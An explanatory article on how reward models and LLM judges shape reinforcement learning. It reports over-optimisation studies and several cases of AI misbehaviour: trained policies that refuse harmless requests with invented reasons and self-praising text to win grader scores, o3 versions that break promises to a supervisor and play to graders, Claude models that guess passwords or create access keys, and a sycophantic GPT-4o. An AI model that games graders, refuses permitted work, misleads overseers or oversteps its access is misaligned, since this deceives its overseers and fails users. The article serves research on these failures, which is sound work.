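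Their main experiments also showed that the data that trains a better policy can train a worse reward model. One method, DeltaQwen, uses no judge. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's answer is better. Training a policy on these pairs with DPO raised its average on four tests by 13.7 points, compared with 4.6 for randomly chosen pairs that a judge had labelled. When the researchers trained reward models on the same data, DeltaQwen's pairs raised the RewardBench 2 score by 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for the random pairs.

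DeltaQwen's advantage came largely from one of the four tests, AlpacaEval 2, and it disappeared when either of two alternatives replaced DPO. Still, a developer who judged the data by the performance of a reward model trained on it would have rejected the best dataset for DPO.

Judges with similar benchmark scores can also produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that did about equally well on three benchmarks, then used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

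### The policy's outputs change

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of outputs, but a policy in training writes new ones after every update. To measure how much this matters, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained several reward models, some on the policy's outputs and some on outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many other models. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback outputs correctly ranked 76.2 per cent of pairs of UltraFeedback outputs, but only 58.7 per cent of pairs written by the policy. One trained only on the policy's outputs ranked 63.0 and 66.0 per cent correctly, respectively. A benchmark made of other models' outputs would therefore give the first reward model a much higher score, although it was less accurate on the outputs it would score in training.

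Even on the right outputs, accuracy counts every mistake equally, while training does not. Raychev and colleagues show this for DPO. If a judge picks the wrong output of a pair, the update changes by

gradient with the wrong label − gradient with the right label = β × gradient of (log ratio of better output − log ratio of worse output)

The effect of a wrong label on training differs from pair to pair. Suppose two judges each label 90 per cent of pairs correctly. One makes its mistakes on pairs of nearly identical stories, where swapping the labels hardly changes the update. The other consistently prefers stories with a stock opening, so its mistakes all push the policy towards writing such openings.

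A judge's mistakes also affect which pairs the policy learns from, because training skips pairs on which the judge contradicts itself. Raychev and colleagues suggest this could explain their results, but they did not keep the data needed to test it.

### A scorer that barely separates outputs teaches slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but most reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between them. Suppose a policy writes four outputs for a prompt, numbered 1 to 4 from worst to best. One scorer gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which ranks them perfectly. Another gives them 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, which gets one of the six pairs wrong. If the advantage is the score minus the average score, the best output's advantage is 0.015 with the first scorer and 0.4 with the second, so the less accurate scorer pushes the policy towards the best output about 27 times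 as hard.

Razin and colleagues describe this property as reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)², over the outputs the policy writes for a prompt

In the example, the variance is 0.000125 for the first scorer and 0.085 for the second. When the variance is low, every advantage is close to zero and so is the gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient can't then grow quickly either, which sets a minimum time for the policy to improve by a given amount:

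minimum training time ∝ 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. This minimum applies to raising the true reward as well as the scorer's own, however accurate the scorer is. For a simplified kind of policy, the researchers also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong is fast. The inaccurate model only has to give one good output a much higher score than everything else.

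Multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100 without giving the policy any new information, so a fair comparison first puts all reward models on the same scale. Even then, a reward model can have low variance if it separates good outputs from terrible ones that the policy never writes, but gives nearly equal scores to the ones the policy does write. The variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and a reward model that trains one policy quickly may train another slowly. This might explain part of the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found.

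To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. They treated scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They used five reward models they had trained, plus one they made by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. The table shows how well each property predicted the rise in true reward after one pass through the prompts.

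| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Reward variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.94 |

The negative figures don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from very few reward models, one of which was deliberately built to be perfectly accurate but slow to raise the true reward. It did raise the true reward more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. That advantage didn't last, because with longer training the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may fall.

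High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough if the scores are inaccurate. In a second experiment with several policies and four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but the true reward did not rise to match, because it was often wrong about which outputs were better.

The argument is weaker for some training methods. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps between scores, though Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held with GRPO. DPO uses only the label on each pair, so reward variance can't explain the results of Raychev and colleagues.

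The quality gap between the two answers in each pair also matters in DPO. Melikidze and colleagues found that pairing two strong answers, with average ratings of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5, raised the policy's average score by 2.3 points, while pairing a strong answer with a weak one, rated 4.75 and 1.97, raised it by 12.7.

In best-of-n sampling, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. The scorer only has to rank the best output first, which a perfectly accurate scorer always does. This probably explains why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results much better than PPO results.

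### Tests that predict training better

Measuring a reward model's accuracy on the prompts the policy will train on can be more useful than measuring it on a general benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared the two across several policies. Accuracy on UltraFeedback prompts from the training set was a much better guide to which reward model would train the best policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the results, and choosing a reward model by that score would often have meant missing a much better one.

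The type of task matters as much as the source of the prompts. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers on long research reports written by AI agents. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had beaten Gemini 2.5 Flash on RewardBench 2, scoring 84.1 to Gemini's 77.7, but on research reports it scored 61.6 to Gemini's 78.9. General-purpose models helped produce the labels, which may have favoured similar graders, although people who held or were studying for doctorates also checked the labels. The paper compared the scorers' rankings without training a policy.

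When the test closely matches the training, accuracy can predict results well. *RoboReward* (2026) trained models to predict rewards from videos of simulated robots and found a strong correlation between the models' accuracy on held-out videos and how well the robots learned. The simulator supplied the true reward, so the labels were reliable. Accuracy was also measured differently, as the average distance between the predicted and true rewards, so a model that gave every video nearly the same reward would have done badly even if it ranked them perfectly.

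Benchmark designers have also started to check their tests against trained policies, as Frick and colleagues did for their benchmark, PPE. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a scorer can follow an individual user's preferences, reports that its scores match best-of-n and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict training outcomes better than its average does. This makes sense if training tends to push a policy toward the kinds of output that the scorer judges least accurately.

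The most direct test is to train a policy with the scorer in a trial run and have a different evaluator rate the policy. This takes more compute than a benchmark, and the run has to be long enough to show later declines. In the comparison of trained and off-the-shelf judges, a trial that ended at step 320 would have measured the trained thinking judge's policy at its peak, just before the policy lost 300 points.

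## What happens when a model is trained hard against its scorer?

A scorer only approximates what developers want, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the scorer rates highly, including outputs it overrates. Early in training, scores and output quality usually rise together. Later, scores can keep rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

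### The rise and fall of the gold score

To track over-optimisation, researchers need an independent measure of quality at many points in training, and human ratings are too expensive to collect that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, treating its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" evaluator to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold evaluator.

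They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by a distance, d, which is the square root of the KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling changes only which outputs come out, and its KL divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

Choosing from 4 outputs gives a KL divergence of 0.64 and a distance of 0.80. Choosing from 1,000 gives 5.91 and 2.43, so the distance grows slowly. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

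best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The starting policy has a gold score of zero. The coefficient α sets how quickly the policy improves at first, and β sets how quickly the damage builds up. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The table uses invented values for best-of-n sampling, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Outputs to choose from | Distance | Gold score |
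|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward model's score for the chosen output rises with each row of the table, because a larger set of outputs contains more high-scoring ones to choose from. The gold score peaks at a distance of α / (2β), which is 2 here, and then falls.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at a distance of e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of 0.6 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.48 at a distance of 7.4, then falls to 0.88 at 15 and to zero at about 20.

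Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 outputs, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The formula still fit, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to data they had already seen. Distances are not comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further for the same improvement but eventually reached a higher gold score.

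### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the reward model explains some of the shortfall but not the decline. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

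If the noise has half the variance of quality, a 3-point increase in the score raises expected quality by 2 points. Expected quality rises less than the score does, but it never falls as the score increases.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. The researchers had observed this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

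With larger reward models, the decline came later and gold scores were higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model any faster than one with 1.2 billion, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

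Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed a law that includes the amount of preference data directly. Their gold evaluator had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had 0.6 billion to 4 billion. The law accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score. A correction for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

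All these curves describe policies that come to exploit a scorer's mistakes without deliberately manipulating it. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once policies could manipulate the scorer, and they thought their own models were too weak to do this.

### Bad answers with high gold scores

Four years later, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to do something similar. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering, as the gold evaluator. It rated outputs from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of those ratings.

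The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning along with its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that was off by three points received 0.89. This second stage mostly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed judgments from 5–10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

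Liu and colleagues used the judges to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B as policies with GRPO. Each policy trained for up to 1,200 steps, during which the gold evaluator scored its answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The results with the non-reasoning judges resembled those of 2022. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. With larger judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

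With the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers checked 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay, invented a reason for each refusal, and added text endorsing its own answer. Someone who saw only a graph of the gold scores could mistake this for a solution to over-optimisation.

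The gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, rated such answers highly even though its prompt included a warning about outputs written to win high scores. Liu and colleagues revised the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the model still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a different judge. The Llama policy scored 89.6 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard's second version, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4, DeepSeek-R1 89.2 and Gemini 2.5 85.2. The policy scored only 39.1 on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics.

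A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, did better on both parts. It scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. Its answers included text that misled GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not reach comparable scores, which the researchers attribute to differences in the starting models.

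### What a high gold score can prove

The judges' accuracy was a poor predictor of these problems. The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed test (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the policies trained with them.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
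| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges had nearly the same agreement but opposite effects, because only one had imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained the same way still produced policies whose gold scores declined, though less severely. Judges that had learned from shorter reasoning also did worse than the judge that wrote about 980 tokens per judgment. One that wrote about 43 tokens led to more severe reward hacking than one that wrote about 200.

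A judge that copies the gold evaluator's reasoning probably copies some of its weaknesses too, so a policy that learns to exploit the judge can also exploit the gold evaluator. This can't be the whole explanation, since no judge had learned from GPT-4.1. Some weaknesses are apparently common to many language models.

The gold-evaluator method is more useful for finding failures than for confirming success. If a policy's scores from its training judge rise while its gold scores fall, the policy is exploiting the judge. If both rise, the policy may be improving, or it may have found a weakness that the two evaluators share, and someone has to read the outputs to find out. Gold scores can also mislead when they are used to rank judges. Raychev and colleagues found that non-reasoning judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues found the reverse, but the policies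 trained by reasoning judges in their study earned their higher gold scores with plainly bad answers.

### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation, but the evidence for it is weak. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would have. At any given distance, the policy with a penalty scored higher on the reward model but not measurably higher on the gold score. They cautioned that other training settings might give a different result.

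Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy. The policy hacked the reward at every weight, much as it did without a penalty. The test covered only one judge and one policy, but its result agrees with the earlier one.

Developers can avoid the decline by stopping training early, if they know when to stop. The training scores don't show when, because they keep rising. Developers can detect the decline with a gold evaluator or regular human ratings, and with enough past runs, they can fit a curve to predict roughly where the peak will be. In the runs with the stronger reasoning judges, though, the gold score never fell, so it would not have triggered a stop. The sudden acceleration after step 700 could have been a warning if someone had then read the outputs.

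An ensemble combines several scorers, for example by taking their average or lowest score. If three scorers give an output 9, 3 and 4, the average is 5.3 and the lowest is 3, so an output that exploits only the first scorer ends up well below 9. Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges or prompts but did not test this. Ensembles help only where the scorers make different mistakes. In their experiments, the Llama policy's answers got high scores from its training judge, from gpt-oss-120b and from GPT-4.1, so an ensemble of all three would probably have rewarded them too.

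### Retraining on new outputs

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes, as Meta did for Llama 2 by collecting comparisons every week. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the gold score becomes

gold score = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

In the earlier example, with α at 0.6 and β at 0.2, one round ending at a distance of 7.4 gives a gold score of 1.48. Two rounds covering the same distance give about 2.50, and four give about 3.53. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the score but may double the cost of collecting labels.

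The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the calculation with repeated training, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds. New labels also help only if the labeller recognises the fault. If gpt-oss-120b had labelled fresh outputs from the Llama policy, it would have marked many of the bad refusals as good.

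### Searching for a reward model's own mistakes

Developers can search for a reward model's mistakes before a policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide the search.

REFORM looks for good answers that score too low by starting with a policy that writes good answers. At each step, it considers only the most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The answer should still be good, because every token was a likely choice for a good policy, but the reward model may give it a low score. To find bad answers that score too high, REFORM starts with a policy trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

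REFORM keeps a new answer only if it reverses a ranking. Suppose the reward model scores a good answer 2.0 and a bad one 0.5. If a new version of the good answer scores 0.1, it ranks below the bad answer, so REFORM adds the two to the training data with the correct label. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5 per cent of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, citing evidence that these pairs influence its training most. They then trained a new reward model on both the old and new pairs.

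The researchers tested REFORM on two public datasets about helpful and harmless answers, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. REFORM found both bad answers that scored too high and good answers that scored too low, while random edits and prompting a larger model could find the first kind but mostly missed the second. The retrained reward models were, on average, less affected when the researchers padded the test answers, repeated or capitalised harmful phrases, or misspelled harmful words. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same, as did the quality of policies trained with PPO and DPO.

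The labels on the new pairs depend on the assumption that the starting policy writes good answers, or bad ones in the reversed case. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this assumption with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, and suggest that human labels would make the data more reliable. The robustness tests also used four fixed kinds of change, whereas a policy in training can keep trying new ones. The researchers present REFORM as a method to combine with others, not as a complete solution to reward hacking.

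### Can a policy learn to seek the grader's approval?

These remedies deal with particular faults in a scorer, but training might also teach a policy a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, since a policy can learn to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all, while a reward-seeker may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

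This makes reward-seeking hard to detect. If a grader rewards honesty, an honest policy and a reward-seeking one give the same answers. Telling the policy in a prompt that the grader rewards something else is not a reliable test, because a capable model may recognise the test and change its answers because of it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the model's beliefs through training instead. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of artificial news articles, memos, style guides and other documents that presented an invented fact as true. In one set, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. A second set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, using about 20 million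 tokens per copy, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. If they described only the grader's preference, a model trained to please users might infer that users shared it. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and started using list comprehensions.

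The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 60 points towards the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean the model's programs follow the users' preference instead.

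To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had been trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that a reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less. Redwood had independently judged that this model had learned reward hacking more weakly.

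### Promises kept and broken

The main experiment compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents left out the grader and set users, the leadership and European law against one another. The training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

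Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and others described the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
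|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at about the same high rate before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task didn't make it dishonest. But it became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said the leadership preferred a finished task. Such good behaviour could disappear if the model stopped believing that anyone was grading it. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

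The versions of o3 also sometimes reasoned openly about graders. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose that example for its clarity, but in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions they examined wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts and acted to satisfy them in 39 to 42 per cent.

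These were unreleased versions without safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that customers used. The trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and the models sometimes failed to recall what they had learned from the documents. The fictional grader checked code, as a verifier does. A policy trained for conversation against a reward model might be more sensitive to graders in conversation, or might not show the effect at all.

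*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a training course, tried to reproduce the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. A single small project can't rule out the effect in other models, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

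### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

One explanation for reward-seeking is that it can work on every kind of task. Suppose a policy trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut to a high score. The policy can use each shortcut in only about 1 per cent of its attempts, so training rarely reinforces it. Working out what the grader rewards can raise scores on all 100. If developers double the number of kinds but keep the total training the same, each shortcut gets half as much reinforcement, while the general strategy gets as much as before. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context.

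*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to propose that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, the less likely a policy is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be before such reasoning takes over. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability of this reasoning multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

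Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. A trait could be a habit, a style of reasoning or a form of misbehaviour. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement learning setups.

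If varied training does favour reward-seeking, developers have a problem, because they usually vary training to stop a policy from relying on a shortcut. This works when the shortcut fails on some of the new tasks. But a policy that correctly works out what each new grader rewards will score well on all of the tasks, so adding more creates no training pressure against reward-seeking.

The o3 results only loosely support this hypothesis. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in one run, so they measured the effect of more training, not more varied training. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of tasks, using the same amount of computing for each, and then compare their grader gaps.

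## How do a scorer's preferences show up in the released model, and who can check?

When a scorer rates one kind of answer slightly too high, the policy can pick up a habit that lasts after training ends. Users may notice the habit, but tracing it to a scorer usually takes training records that only the developer has. OpenAI has published two such investigations, one into flattery and one into goblins, and Anthropic has described a similar case involving guessed passwords.

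### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

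OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), was published on 2 May and described the change in the rewards. Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage.

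OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several weighted reward signals at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

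OpenAI didn't publish the weights, so I use invented numbers to show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
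| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The two scorers are the same in every row, but in the last row training starts to favour flattery. Someone who tested only the primary scorer would find nothing wrong.

The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought several changes may have combined badly even though each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal, so the size of that signal's effect is unknown.

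The two accounts also leave it unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. The first describes them as a normal part of shaping the model's behaviour, while the second says the update added a reward based on them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings as an extra reward, and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. The accounts could both be right if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

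### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly checking whether the update had increased the approval that the new reward had trained the model to get.

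Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy, but it had not asked these testers to look for it, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI relied on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behaviour problems could block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also said it was revising how it collected and used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would carry much more weight.

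### Where the goblins came from

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors. The company took several months to explain why. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality meant to be playful and enthusiastic about science.

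The first clue came from ChatGPT's traffic, where the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. They were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked.

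OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI suggests a loop in which the reward makes a word more common, the policy's outputs become training examples, and imitating those examples makes the word more common still.

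This loop makes a scorer's preference hard to remove. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training. Although that model never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction not to mention them to Codex, its programming tool.

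The evidence for this explanation is better than the evidence for the sycophancy episode, because OpenAI measured the scorer's preference directly. The evidence about the spread is still indirect, because OpenAI didn't report training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, which would show how many goblins appear anyway. OpenAI also didn't say whether the reward came from a trained reward model or a prompted grader.

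### Guessed passwords

A reward can also teach a bad habit even when the scorer correctly judges whether a task is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the training and testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen. A few began at a login page but supplied no password. Training rewarded models that got past the page by guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, by creating new access keys.

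Anthropic noticed this during training and wrote a test using other computer tasks that lacked this fault in training. Every production Claude model tried to guess login details in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic steps in about 20 per cent. Since all the models did it, the test can't show how much of the behaviour came from this training run. Anthropic then checked all its computer-use environments and found that about half either rewarded such tricks or allowed them. It temporarily removed those environments from future runs, but too late to affect the models it was about to release.

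### What open reward models rate highest

In all three cases, the company investigated its own scorer. Outsiders can do this only with reward models whose weights are public. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten high-ranking open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

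Researchers who test every possible answer don't have to guess which ones a scorer might rate highly. The average score was about −30 for one model and 17 for another, so the researchers compared rankings instead of raw scores.

Two reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, ranked tokens differently. The Gemma model scored versions of "love" highest, followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were violent words and slurs, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code. But the Llama model's second-lowest token was "homosexuals", and "blacks" was near the bottom for the Gemma model.

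To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices among more than 7,300 things, people and concepts. The table shows some of the largest differences. A rank of 1 is the highest.

| Item | Rank from people | Average rank from the reward models |
|---|---|---|
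| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 202.6 | 6,591 |

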